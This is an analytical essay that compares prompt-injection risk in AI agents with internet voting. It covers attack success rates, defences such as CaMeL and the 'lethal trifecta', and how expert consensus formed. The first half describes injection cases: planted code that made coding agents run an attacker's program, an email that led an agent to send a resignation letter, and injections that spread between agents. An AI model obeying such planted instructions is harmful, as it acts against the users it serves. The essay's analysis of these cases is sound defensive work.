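OpenAI gets its main figures from GPT-Red, a model it trained to write prompt injections. OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a replica of the arena Dziemian and colleagues had used, where it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI trains its new models on GPT-Red's attacks and then tests them with GPT-Red. A high score therefore shows that a model can resist a strong attacker it has trained against, but an attacker with a different style might do better.

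OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "defender success rate averaged per defender query", which is roughly the share of attacks that the model withstands. On indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79%, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18 in one generation.

OpenAI plots the result for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, in a chart and gives no number in the text. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes that score, and 95.80% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, from an analysis by a blog called CellCog. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the older GPT-5.6 Luna a failure rate of 2.94%, a score of 97.06%. A drop to 95.80% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that Luna improved substantially. Perhaps OpenAI changed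 the attacks between the two tests, or perhaps CellCog misread the chart. The 97.13% for Sol may well be right, but it is second-hand.

OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra with 1,810 attacks collected from its public competitions. If an attacker got 15 tries at a scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated 27.0% chance of giving way at least once, and Astra's chance was 8.5%. That is much worse than the 99.79% figure would imply, since 15 independent attempts with a 0.21% chance each would produce at least one success only about 3% of the time. The two tests use different attacks and scenarios, so both figures can be correct, but a buyer who saw only the 99.79% would overestimate Astra's resistance to attack.

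In tests of Dots, which run on Astra, human testers found weaknesses that GPT-Red, a very strong automated attacker, did not. OpenAI simulated 100 mailboxes, each of which received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red kept rewriting a single email in response to what the agent did, and all 2,638 attempts failed. After the human tests, OpenAI tightened its rules on when the agent must ask the user, and retested some of the cases. It wrote that it was still addressing "known vulnerabilities", and that the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

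### One hundred attempts

A failure rate of a few percent can give an attacker who tries repeatedly a high chance of success. The 97.13% reported for GPT-6 Sol would correspond to a 2.87% chance of success per attempt. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9713^100). At Astra's 0.21%, the chance is about 19%.

But attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6 give success rates for one attempt and for many, so readers can compare the calculation with the reported results.

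| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks by Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks by Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are lower because some situations are much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, for example, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts. An average of 2.87% could mean that every scenario has a 2.87% chance of failing at each attempt, which leads to the 95% above. It could also mean that 2.87% of scenarios fail every time and the rest never do, in which case 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. If the attacker learns nothing between attempts, the true figure for 100 attempts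 must lie between 2.87% and 95%, and the average alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

Real attackers do learn. They can also buy access to the same model, practise in private and send only the text that worked, so that the victim's agent receives one attempt instead of 100. An attack that works on one copy of a model may also work on the agents of everyone who uses that model in a similar way. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers found injections that spread by themselves in simulated environments. A hijacked agent copied the attack into the emails, files and Slack posts it wrote, where other agents would read it.

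Internet voting has the same problem of scale, but the companies that run agents are in a better position to respond. They can search their records for the attack and train the model against it, and unlike election officials, they don't have to declare a winner by a fixed date.

The claim that no model resists every injection fits the record so far, but it differs in kind from the case against internet voting. Voters can't prove that their phones changed their votes because the ballot is secret, and no improvement in software removes that conflict between secrecy and proof. No comparable conflict is known that would stop a model's failure rate from falling further, and the rate has been falling fast. But there is still no way to show that it has reached zero, and an attacker needs only one case that the testers missed.

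### Can a system be safe if its model is not?

A model that can't tell instructions from data with certainty can still be harmless. If it summarises a web page and has no tools, private data or memory, an injection can only spoil the summary. That may mislead a reader who trusts it, but it doesn't let the attacker read her mail. So the claim that no system containing such a model can be safe is false as it stands. The question is how much such a system can do before it becomes dangerous.

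Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a US policy research institute, asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to check other people's open-source code for security holes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that both agents ran in a mode in which they approved their own commands, and that the Claude models included Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Instructions planted in the code led the agents to run the attacker's program on the user's machine. The institute concluded that such risks "cannot be resolved with the current design of LLMs", because the models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions.

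The experiment shows that the protections in those products failed on a task the companies advertise, but it can't show that every possible protection would fail. "Cannot distinguish" is also too strong, because a model that withstands 99.79% of a strong attacker's attempts can make some distinction, though not with certainty. The institute's practical advice is narrower than its conclusion and leaves room for agents with fewer powers. The institute warns against any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or whose output feeds an unprotected automated process or a safety-critical decision.

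System designers also assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and their reply is to use ordinary software to limit what the model can then do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, argues in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that choices about an agent's memory, permissions and delegation of work can either contain an injection or amplify it.

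The most thorough version is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. For the trip to the conference it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the invitation, extracts the place and dates, searches for hotels, books one and emails the organisers.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line.
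3. When a line requires reading outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a date.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every use of a tool, it checks these records against written rules. If the action would break a rule, it refuses or asks the user.

If a hotel review contains hidden instructions to forward the user's mail, only the model without tools reads them. Even if that model follows them completely, it can only return a wrong value, because the program has no line that forwards mail. The program depends only on the user's request, so the review can't change it, just as data can't change the structure of a parameterised query.

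The values themselves have no such protection. A dishonest review can still get the user a bad hotel. The organisers' address comes from the invitation, so a forged invitation could make the agent send her travel dates to a stranger unless a rule requires it to check with her first. Somebody has to write those rules, and the interpreter must not have bugs. Software of this kind does have bugs. Cross describes two flaws that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. They let injected text trigger unauthorised code because of how the framework connected the model's output to tools. Flaws like these make a system insecure as built, but they don't make it impossible to secure.

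CaMeL made an agent moderately less useful on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL's guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It can't do some tasks that people would particularly like to hand over, such as carrying out a list of jobs in an email, because the planner would have to read the email before writing the program. AgentDojo's tasks are also short. CaMeL would probably reduce usefulness more for an agent that monitors the housing market for weeks and decides what to do next based on what it finds.

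Microsoft's related design, FIDES, labels information by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and blocks actions that would combine the labels in a forbidden way. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a way to prevent indirect injection deterministically, which means by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. *We Need a Same-Origin Policy for AI Agents*, by jeybird248, proposes borrowing a rule from web browsers, which stop a script on one site from reading what the user has open on another. A strict version of this rule would protect a user's mailbox from a hotel's website, but booking a trip means carrying information from one to the other, so the user would have to permit exceptions.

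In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison argued for a simpler rule that needs no special interpreter: no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He called that combination the "lethal trifecta". If any one of the three is missing, an attacker can't use the agent to steal the user's secrets. The rule has to cover every way of sending data out, including loading a web address, since an agent can put stolen text in the address. It protects only secrets, so a hijacked agent with no way to communicate could still delete the user's files.

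To arrange the trip to the conference, the agent needs the mailbox, which is private, and the invitation and hotel pages, which strangers wrote. It also has to send a booking and an email. Without the mailbox, the user must copy out the details herself. Without outside pages, the agent can't find a hotel. If it can't send anything, it can prepare the booking, but she has to make it. An agent with any one of these limits is still useful, but considerably less so than the one she wanted.

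### Can a general agent be safe?

Suppose a user tells her agent to look after her email while she is away and do whatever the messages require. She has asked it to take instructions from people she hasn't named, in messages she hasn't seen. A design that kept strangers from instructing the agent would remove the function she asked for. A better model could guess more accurately what she would have wanted, but it couldn't guarantee that it had guessed correctly. "Unsecurable" seems the right word for this kind of agent. The reason resembles the one in voting, where a voter could show a vote buyer any proof of her vote that she could show officials.

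Defenders of agents can argue that human assistants have the same weakness. Con artists fool secretaries every day, yet nobody calls secretaries unsecurable. Employers limit what a secretary may sign, keep records, and accept some losses. This is a good argument for treating agents as a risk to manage, and it holds for many tasks. It works less well for an agent that millions of people use because an attacker, unlike someone trying to fool a secretary, can practice in private on an exact copy and then use the same trick on all the others.

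Most requests are narrower than "do whatever the messages require", and for those the answer depends on which limits the user will accept and what enforces them. In CaMeL, software outside the model blocks forbidden actions. OpenAI relies partly on a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI tested the policy's effect on Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. This tested the model's care, not its resistance to injection. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% of cases, while data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). A rule that the model itself has to follow is useful, but an attacker who has fooled the model may be able to get it to ignore the rule too. OpenAI also uses a second model to review some of an agent's commands,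 which adds protection, but that model can also make mistakes.

Every design described here asks the user when its rules don't settle a case, but asking more often won't necessarily make a general agent safer. The AI Now Institute warns that people who face many such requests under time pressure develop "prompt fatigue" and approve them without checking them properly. The more an agent asks, the less protection each approval provides, and an agent that asks about everything no longer saves its user any work.

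## How expert agreement was reached and passed on

Most people who decide about internet voting or AI agents can't check the technical arguments themselves, so they have to rely on what experts agree on. Some forms of expert agreement are much better evidence than others.

A warning from a few specialists shows that people who examined a system closely found a serious problem, but it can't show how many of their colleagues would agree. A signed statement shows that a larger group will put their names to a claim, but its organisers choose whom to ask, and nobody counts the refusals. For a consensus report, an institution appoints a panel with different backgrounds, whose members hear witnesses and must agree on a text. Such a report is the best evidence of what informed people conclude after answering each other's arguments. An agency risk assessment shows what a government body is prepared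 to tell the officials who must act on its advice, and it usually leaves the decision to them.

### Four reviewers and the Pentagon

In January 2004, four computer scientists put an end to the most ambitious internet voting project the US government had tried. The Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE) would have let up to 100,000 military and overseas voters register and vote from any Windows PC with an internet connection. Seven states had signed up. According to Government Executive's *Voted Down* (2004), the Pentagon office that helps these voters spent $22 million on it. The office had tried internet voting with 84 voters in 2000, and in its report on that trial it advised dealing with the technical problems before having tens of thousands of people vote online. The year after that report, it hired the consulting firm Accenture to build SERVE.

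The office then asked ten outside experts to review the system under a contract with the California Institute of Technology (Route Fifty, *Some security analysts cast a 'no' vote*, 2004). Thad Hall, one of the ten, said the organisers had "explicitly involved people that we knew would say SERVE is a bad idea". The group planned to publish a joint report once it reached consensus, but four members published their own report first and gave the New York Times an exclusive copy.

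In *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)*, Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues (2004) blamed the design of the PC and the internet, which no change to SERVE could fix. They praised the builders' skill, doubted that any other team could do better, and called the task "essentially impossible". They also worried that if the trial seemed to go well, most people would take that as proof that the system was secure.

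Ten days after the story broke, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz cancelled the use of SERVE in that year's elections. Garamone (2004), in *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans*, reports that Wolfowitz would reconsider only if researchers could prove that the system kept votes intact. Several groups for Americans abroad, including Republicans Abroad and Democrats Abroad, had already opposed using SERVE that year, even though it was meant to help the people they represented.

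The other reviewers had reason to complain. Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the few computer scientists who supported internet voting, said the whole group had already debated every point in the critics' report. He also said that a table of attack probabilities the critics had shown the group was guesswork. In the published report, the four critics wrote that nobody could estimate the probability of a successful attack, which partly supports his objection. But Wolfowitz's reason for the decision was that the department could not ensure the legitimacy of the votes. That would be true even if no attack ever came, so the decision didn't depend on a probability.

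The SERVE report is therefore weak evidence of a consensus. Four of the ten reviewers signed it, the organisers had chosen known critics, and at least two of the other six, Shamos and the Caltech political scientist Michael Alvarez, disagreed in public. Alvarez told The Christian Science Monitor (*New reports cast doubt on Internet voting*) that he hoped the trial would continue. He argued that Americans overseas were among the most disenfranchised voters, and that SERVE would test accessibility and usability as well as security.

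### Two panels and four agencies

The National Academies, which advise the United States on science, worked more slowly. Two university presidents chaired the 14-member committee that wrote their report *Securing the Vote* (2018). Besides computer scientists, the committee included people who had run elections, a political scientist, a sociologist and a law professor. The chairs recalled in the preface that in 2016 they had suspected they would find elections moving towards remote voting over the internet. By the committee's first meeting, in April 2017, reports of foreign attacks on American elections had changed its priorities.

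According to National Academies records, the committee also heard presentations by employees of Scytl, Everyone Counts and Democracy Live, companies that sold online voting products, and by Joe Kiniry, who later helped lead the development of VoteSecure. The committee still concluded that nobody should return marked ballots over the internet for now. It found that end-to-end verifiable protocols could not secure internet voting by themselves, "even in theory", but it favoured trials of such protocols in elections that use paper ballots.

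In 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Election Assistance Commission, the FBI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a joint risk assessment, which they reissued in 2024. The four federal agencies rated sending blank ballots to voters electronically as low risk, marking ballots on a screen as moderate, and returning marked ballots electronically as high, even with safeguards. They recommended returning ballots on paper.

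The same document gives several pages of advice to election offices that accept electronic ballots anyway, such as printing each ballot and opening emailed ballots on a computer used for nothing else. The agencies recognised that some state laws require electronic return, and advised limiting it to voters with no other way to get a ballot counted. Some readers will see this guidance as realistic, while others will see it as permission to accept electronic ballots. Officials can lawfully ignore the agencies' advice against electronic return, so the agencies have some reason to help those who do.

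Bradley Tusk's philanthropy paid for the next panel. Tusk wanted technical standards that a secure product could meet, and the Center for Security in Politics at the University of California, Berkeley, convened the panel to consider them. In *Working Group Statement on Developing Standards for Internet Ballot Return*, Alvarez, Garcia and colleagues (2022) concluded that drafting responsible standards was not feasible at the time. Common Cause, which opposes internet voting, added in its press release *New Berkeley Report Prompts Call* that Tusk had committed $10 million to building a product and that his organisation had promised its developers would follow the panel's recommendations.

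A sponsor's influence usually favors the opposite result, so this finding deserves more weight than another warning from known opponents. Michael Alvarez, one of the 13 members, had wanted SERVE to go ahead in 2004, yet he endorsed the finding 18 years later. He may not have changed his mind about trials, since a person can support an experiment and still think that standards for general use are premature. But his endorsement shows that the agreement extended beyond the people who had opposed internet voting from the start.

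### How many of them are the same people?

The 21 computer scientists who signed the January 2026 statement wrote that the "scientific consensus for decades" had been that no known technology can secure internet voting. Comparing the names on the documents behind that phrase shows how far each document added new experts. The comparison includes R Street's *Letter to Governors and Secretaries of State*, which 47 people signed in 2020, when the pandemic had officials looking for alternatives to polling places.

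| Document | Authors or signers | Of these, signed again in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson and colleagues, 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| National Academies, 2018 | 14 | 3 |
| R Street letter, 2020 | 47 | 12 |
| Alvarez and colleagues, 2022 | 13 | 2 |

Four more of the 2026 signers had reviewed the National Academies report in draft, though reviewers don't endorse the conclusions. In all, 15 of the 21 had been an author, signer or reviewer of at least one of the earlier documents. Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer, appears in the last three rows of the table and again in 2026.

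So the documents are not five independent judgments. The overlap matters less because readers don't have to rely on the signers' word: anyone with the training can check their arguments and repeat the published attacks. The overlap is also mainly among the signed statements. Most members of the two panels signed nothing in 2026, and both panels reached much the same technical conclusion.

The selection of documents is a separate problem. Verified Voting's *Consensus Studies Examining Internet Voting* (2024) lists five, all American. One is a Senate committee report that advised states to "resist pushes for online voting". It shows that the technical advice had persuaded politicians, but it adds no technical finding. The National Academies' listed witnesses include no Estonian or Swiss election official. Of the 21 people who signed in 2026, 20 gave an American affiliation. The signers included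 no election administrator and no organisation of disabled or overseas voters.

The 2026 statement doesn't mention Estonia. A reader commented on this on the CITP Blog, and one of the signers, who had once evaluated a Dutch system with a developer of Estonia's, replied. The signer wrote that Estonia's system faces the threat of malware and depends on honest election authorities and card makers, and that past success doesn't guarantee future success. This is a reasonable reply to the best-known counterexample, and the statement should have included it.

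### Where the dissenters disagree

The title of the 2026 statement makes two claims, that internet voting is insecure and that public elections should not use it. The second also depends on how much risk is acceptable, and compared with what. Computer scientists have special authority on the first claim. On the second, they know more than most people about the security risk, but someone still has to decide how many late or missing paper ballots would justify accepting a given chance of undetected fraud.

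The developers of verifiable systems accept most of the first claim. Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman of VoteSecure called the criticism about malware on voters' phones "correct" and said it applied to every such system. They also wrote that they "make no claim of receipt-freeness", meaning that a voter might be able to prove her vote to a buyer. A Daniel M. Zimmerman, apparently the same man, had signed the 2020 letter against internet voting. Another developer, who leads work on the DAVINCI protocol, commented under the 2026 statement that no cryptography can fully fix an infected phone and suggested starting with lower-stakes votes. These developers disagree with the signers mainly about what to do until the problem is solved.

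Officials abroad disagree for different reasons. Estonia's electoral committee disputed the factual claim when it rejected the 2014 security analysis. Swiss authorities limit the risk by licensing internet voting for only part of the electorate. That is a decision about how much risk to accept, and a computer scientist could agree with every technical premise and still find it defensible.

American election officials can avoid the issue. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Balancing Security, Access, and Privacy in Electronic Ballot Transmission*, which a task force of state and local officials endorsed unanimously, sets out good practice for electronic return without arguing for more or less of it. For many of these officials, a legislature has already decided whether to use it.

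The National Academies committee made a value judgement when it wrote that the current risks were "more significant than the benefits". Its discussion of internet voting quantifies neither the risks nor the benefits. The four agencies were more careful, writing that officials, network defenders and the public may disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

Critics answer that people can sensibly choose a level of risk only if they can later learn how things turned out. If altered votes leave no evidence, a county that accepts the risk may never find out that it chose badly. This is a strong argument against offering internet voting to everyone. It is weaker for a soldier whose paper ballot would arrive after the deadline, because her alternative is no vote at all. The agencies' exception covers her, but the 2026 statement has no such exception. Nearly all experts agree that no known system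 meets the requirements. American experts also broadly agree that the general public shouldn't vote over the internet, but experts don't all agree on whether anyone should.

### The makers of agents agree with their critics

Experts agreed about prompt injection much faster. The term dates from 2022, and by December 2025 a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and one of the largest makers of agents had both written that the problem might never go away.

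In a British blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warned web developers against expecting a complete fix like the one they have for SQL injection. He was cautious in calling it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent the attacks, but firmer in telling security teams to treat them as a residual risk (one that remains after safeguards and that somebody has to accept). He advised developers to use ordinary software to limit what a system can do, to log its actions, and to distrust any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, it may not be a good use for a language model.

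Two weeks later OpenAI, which sells an AI agent, made the same admission. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. Atlas is OpenAI's browser, with an agent that can click and type for the user. The post describes an attack found by OpenAI's own automated attacker. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. OpenAI published this along with an announcement that it had trained a more resistant model.

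*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) reports a conference talk by Ariel Fogel. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications. Fogel contributes to OWASP but works for the security company Pillar Security, so the talk is one specialist's warning and not an OWASP position. He said that most organisations "are deploying agents faster than they can govern them". He also said that lists of pre-approved commands, a standard protection, had made some attacks easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list.

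On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance advising caution with AI agents from six government agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to work out in advance what could go wrong and to consider whether using a simpler tool, or dropping a low-value process entirely, would be less risky. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) accepts that agents can automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks.

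In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). CISA and NIST also helped write the assessment that recommended returning ballots on paper, but their advice on agents is about how to adopt them and what to do when one goes wrong.

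This agreement has weak points too. None of these documents comes from a panel that heard opposing witnesses, and they come from a small circle. David C and Fogel both draw on the ideas of the programmer Simon Willison, and the British centre that published the blog post also co-wrote the joint guidance. The December 2025 statements predate the steep fall in attack success rates that Anthropic and OpenAI measured in 2026, so they are not good evidence of how easily attackers fool current models. Even a very low attack success rate would still be consistent with the claim that the problem may never be fully solved.

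The main difference from voting is that OpenAI admitted the problem itself, in a public post about its own product. Tusk's foundation announced that secure mobile voting was "within reach", while its developers made their concessions in replies to critics on a website for programmers. A company has little to gain from exaggerating a weakness in what it sells, so OpenAI's admission is good evidence that the weakness is real. The admission harms the company less than it might seem to, because competing agents have the same weakness. Agents can spread even when experts and makers agree completely about the facts, because they haven't agreed that people should avoid using them.

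### Letters, testimony and product warnings

Opponents of internet voting have to make their case again wherever somebody proposes it. Schneier (2026), in *Internet Voting is Too Insecure for Use in Elections*, introduced the January statement by remarking that the idea "comes back again and again" however often experts object. SERVE had one owner, and one official could cancel it, but the 2020 letter had to address governors and secretaries of state across the country, urging them to expand postal and early voting instead.

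In February 2026, for example, a committee of Maryland's House of Delegates was considering House Bill 1066, which would have allowed some voters to return ballots over the internet. Verified Voting (2026) and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, each sent a letter of about two pages citing the consensus. Verified Voting's letter came from C.Jay Coles, its deputy director of legislative affairs, who a year earlier had asked Maryland legislators to narrow the mission of a proposed working group so that it could not approve electronic return. That request is understandable from someone who considers the question closed, but the Berkeley group was persuasive because its sponsor had hoped for a different answer.

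Both letters get the gist of the evidence right but lose some detail. The Brennan Center wrote that the four agencies had concluded that internet return "cannot be secured", but the agencies' own phrase was "difficult, if not impossible, at this time". Verified Voting quoted the 21 signers as writing that decades of work on "[electronic ballot return] systems" had produced no solution, but the original sentence is about end-to-end verifiable systems. The signers also hold the broader view, so the substitution doesn't misrepresent them, but legislators can't tell from the letter that the finding was about the best designs.

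The more serious omission is the agencies' exception for voters with no other way to return a ballot. Neither letter mentions it, although Verified Voting described the bill as covering only "certain voters". The file of testimony does include the full assessment, but legislators may not have read that far. Both letters also cite statements from 2015 and 2016 by the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, taken from newspaper articles. A vendor's lobbyist could use any of this to make the bill's opponents look careless, though none of it undermines the case against the bill.

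The company that warns about an agent's risks is usually also the one selling it. OpenAI publishes its measurements in system cards, long technical reports that accompany new models, and few customers are likely to read them. Its December 2025 post gives Atlas users simpler advice. It tells them to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task doesn't need an account, to check each confirmation request, and to avoid broad instructions such as reviewing their email and taking whatever action is needed. This advice is sensible, but it makes users responsible for much of the protection and discourages one of the things they would most like an agent to do.

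### Does hearing about a consensus change anything?

Psychologists have tested whether telling people that experts agree changes their beliefs, mostly using climate change. In a typical experiment, some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, others read something unrelated, and the researchers compare the two groups' beliefs. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but changed their own beliefs about the facts by only 0.12. The average person who read the message would therefore rank above about 71% of those who didn't on estimated agreement, but above only about 55% on their own beliefs, where 50% would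 mean no effect.

Policy views change even less. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people. Telling participants about the consensus reduced their misperceptions of it by 0.47 standard deviations and strengthened their own beliefs about climate change by at most 0.10. It had no direct effect on their support for public action.

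Messages about expert agreement work better when they concern something people can easily do. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues found in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022) that people in the Czech Republic thought about half of doctors trusted the vaccines, when about 90% did. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by about four percentage points, and the effect lasted for months.

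The closest evidence on officials comes from Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). Their municipalities became ten percentage points more likely to send such letters. But the mayors heard a research finding rather than a consensus message, and acting on it could bring in more tax revenue. A council that heeds a warning about internet voting has to give up something its residents may like.

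An official who hears mainly from vendors will probably also hear that the experts are out of date, and competing messages can cancel each other out. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*. Telling participants about the scientific consensus raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. When participants also saw a misleading petition that claimed thousands of scientists disagreed, the gain almost disappeared. A detailed advance warning about the petition preserved nearly two thirds of the gain. A vendor's presentation may be more honest than that petition, but it can have a similar effect on a town clerk who has no way to judge which side is right. The Brennan Center told Maryland's legislators that federal agencies had cut back their security support for local election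 offices, which leaves those offices with fewer independent people to ask.

Nobody in these experiments was choosing a voting system or an AI agent, so the results can only suggest what would work. They give little reason to expect that another statement alone will change many decisions. An official may learn that experts object and still believe a vendor who promises that the new product is different. It would probably help to warn officials about that promise in advance and to give them a specific question for the vendor, such as what the election office should do when ten voters report that the system changed their votes. The Czech and Brazilian results also support recommending an easy alternative. The four agencies had one for overseas voters, which was to send the blank ballot electronically and have the voter post it back on paper.

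## The demand for convenience and access

People want internet voting for different reasons, and some of them could get what they want without it. An overseas voter with a printer and a reliable postal service, for example, can mail a paper ballot home. That option doesn't help a blind voter who can't mark paper, and it has little appeal for a commuter who wants to vote from the train or a town clerk who can't find enough poll workers.

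Officials often present the reasons together. In *2026 Municipal and School Board Election*, Marshall (2025), the clerk of Springwater, Ontario, advised the township's council to keep internet and telephone voting. She wrote that people with mobility problems could vote from home and busy people from work, that results would come quickly, and that the township could manage with about eight staff instead of training up to 40 extra election workers. Of these voters, only those who can't easily leave home might otherwise be unable to vote.

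### Soldiers, citizens abroad and voters with disabilities

Soldiers and citizens abroad mainly need enough time for their ballots to arrive. Military mail to the United States is supposed to take 7 to 13 days, depending on the region, and often takes longer. According to Overseas Vote Foundation's *Marked and Missed*, election offices counted more than 96% of the ballots that military and overseas voters returned in 2024, and late arrival was the most common reason for rejecting the rest.

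The same paper reports that 15% of active-duty military voters in 2024 received their ballot too late or never received it. That figure concerns the delivery of blank ballots, so it isn't an argument for internet voting. Federal law already requires states to offer to send blank ballots electronically, and an online return portal can't help a voter who never received a ballot.

The Overseas Vote Foundation wants Congress to require states to accept ballots postmarked by election day for at least ten days afterward. Many states have such grace periods, but when the foundation wrote, the Supreme Court was considering whether federal law allows them. Voting Rights Lab's *What Comes After Watson?*, written while the same case was pending, recommends online return portals for military and overseas voters, and in several states for voters with disabilities too. Both groups worry about late ballots,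 but they disagree about the remedy. A ten-day grace period would allow most slightly late ballots to be counted without putting any votes online. It wouldn't help if a ballot from Argentina took six weeks to reach Texas, as one postcard the foundation mentions did.

Late mail also explains only part of the low turnout abroad. An estimated 11% of voting-age US citizens living abroad voted in 2024, compared with 76.1% of voters at home. The Pentagon's voting assistance office attributes 13 percentage points of the gap, about a fifth, to real or perceived obstacles in the voting process, so even a perfect way to return ballots would leave most of it.

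Voters with disabilities need to vote privately and independently, and more time doesn't help them do that. David Lepofsky, a blind Canadian lawyer and disability advocate, complained in 2021 that he could not mark a postal ballot in the federal election by himself. In an interview quoted by Dumé (2026) in *Election 2026*, he said he lacked the right to mark his own ballot privately and independently and to verify the mark.

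Remote accessible vote by mail gives such a voter much of this. It works as follows:

1. The election office sends the voter an electronic ballot.
2. She marks it on her own computer, using a screen reader or whatever other equipment she normally uses.
3. She prints the marked ballot and puts it in an envelope with a signed declaration.
4. She posts it or puts it in an official drop box.

Voters return their ballots on paper, so officials can recount them if someone disputes the result. California uses this method for voters with disabilities, who must print their ballots and cannot return them electronically, according to Voting Rights Lab.

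Marking a ballot on a screen, then printing and mailing it, still doesn't work for people who have no printer or can't handle paper. Someone with little use of her hands may mark the ballot alone but need a helper to fold it, and the helper may see her choices. A blind voter can't read the printout to check that it matches what she heard from the screen reader. She can have a phone app read it aloud, but then she has to trust the app. The method also doesn't solve the problem of slow mail.

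Polling places can serve some of these voters. Toronto has accessible voting machines at its advance polls and on election day, as Dumé notes, but a voter has to get to them. The strongest cases for internet voting are therefore the soldier whose ballot would miss any reasonable deadline and the person who can't leave home and can't handle paper without help.

These voters are few, which limits the harm an attacker can do. Anchorage, Alaska, allows electronic return in its local elections for people who can't vote by post. *No, Anchorage isn't turning to by-phone elections* (The Alaska Current, 2025) reports that 147 of 60,455 ballots, or 0.24%, came back that way in 2025. An attacker who switched all of them from one candidate to another would change the margin by 294 votes, which could decide only a very close race. Even this narrow group includes people who use the option for convenience.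 An Anchorage official spoke happily of selfies from holidaymakers who had voted from Spain.

### Convenience for voters and savings for clerks

Many voters like internet voting when they can get it. In Halton Hills, Ontario, 49% of votes were cast online in 2022, the year the town introduced it, according to HaltonHillsToday's *Halton Hills seeking new voting equipment provider for next municipal election*. Chatham-Kent, in the southwest of the province, had more than 12,300 online voters in October 2026, up from its previous record of just under 9,800 in 2018, according to The Chatham Voice's *Internet voting breaks records in C-K* (2026). Norway tried internet voting in ten municipalities in 2011 and twelve in 2013. ISF's *Internettvalg*, an evaluation of the 2013 trial, found that more than nine in ten residents of the trial municipalities wanted the country to introduce it, as did seven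 in ten people nationwide. Online voters gave ease as their main reason, followed by curiosity.

Remote accessible vote by mail can't satisfy this demand, because these voters want to avoid printing and posting a ballot. Longer early voting and postal ballots sent automatically to everyone would satisfy part of it. But people who want convenience are easily put off by extra steps. In *Reducing the Cost of Voting*, Goodman and Stokes found that the share of voters in Ontario municipalities who voted online was about 38 percentage points higher where they didn't have to register for it first.

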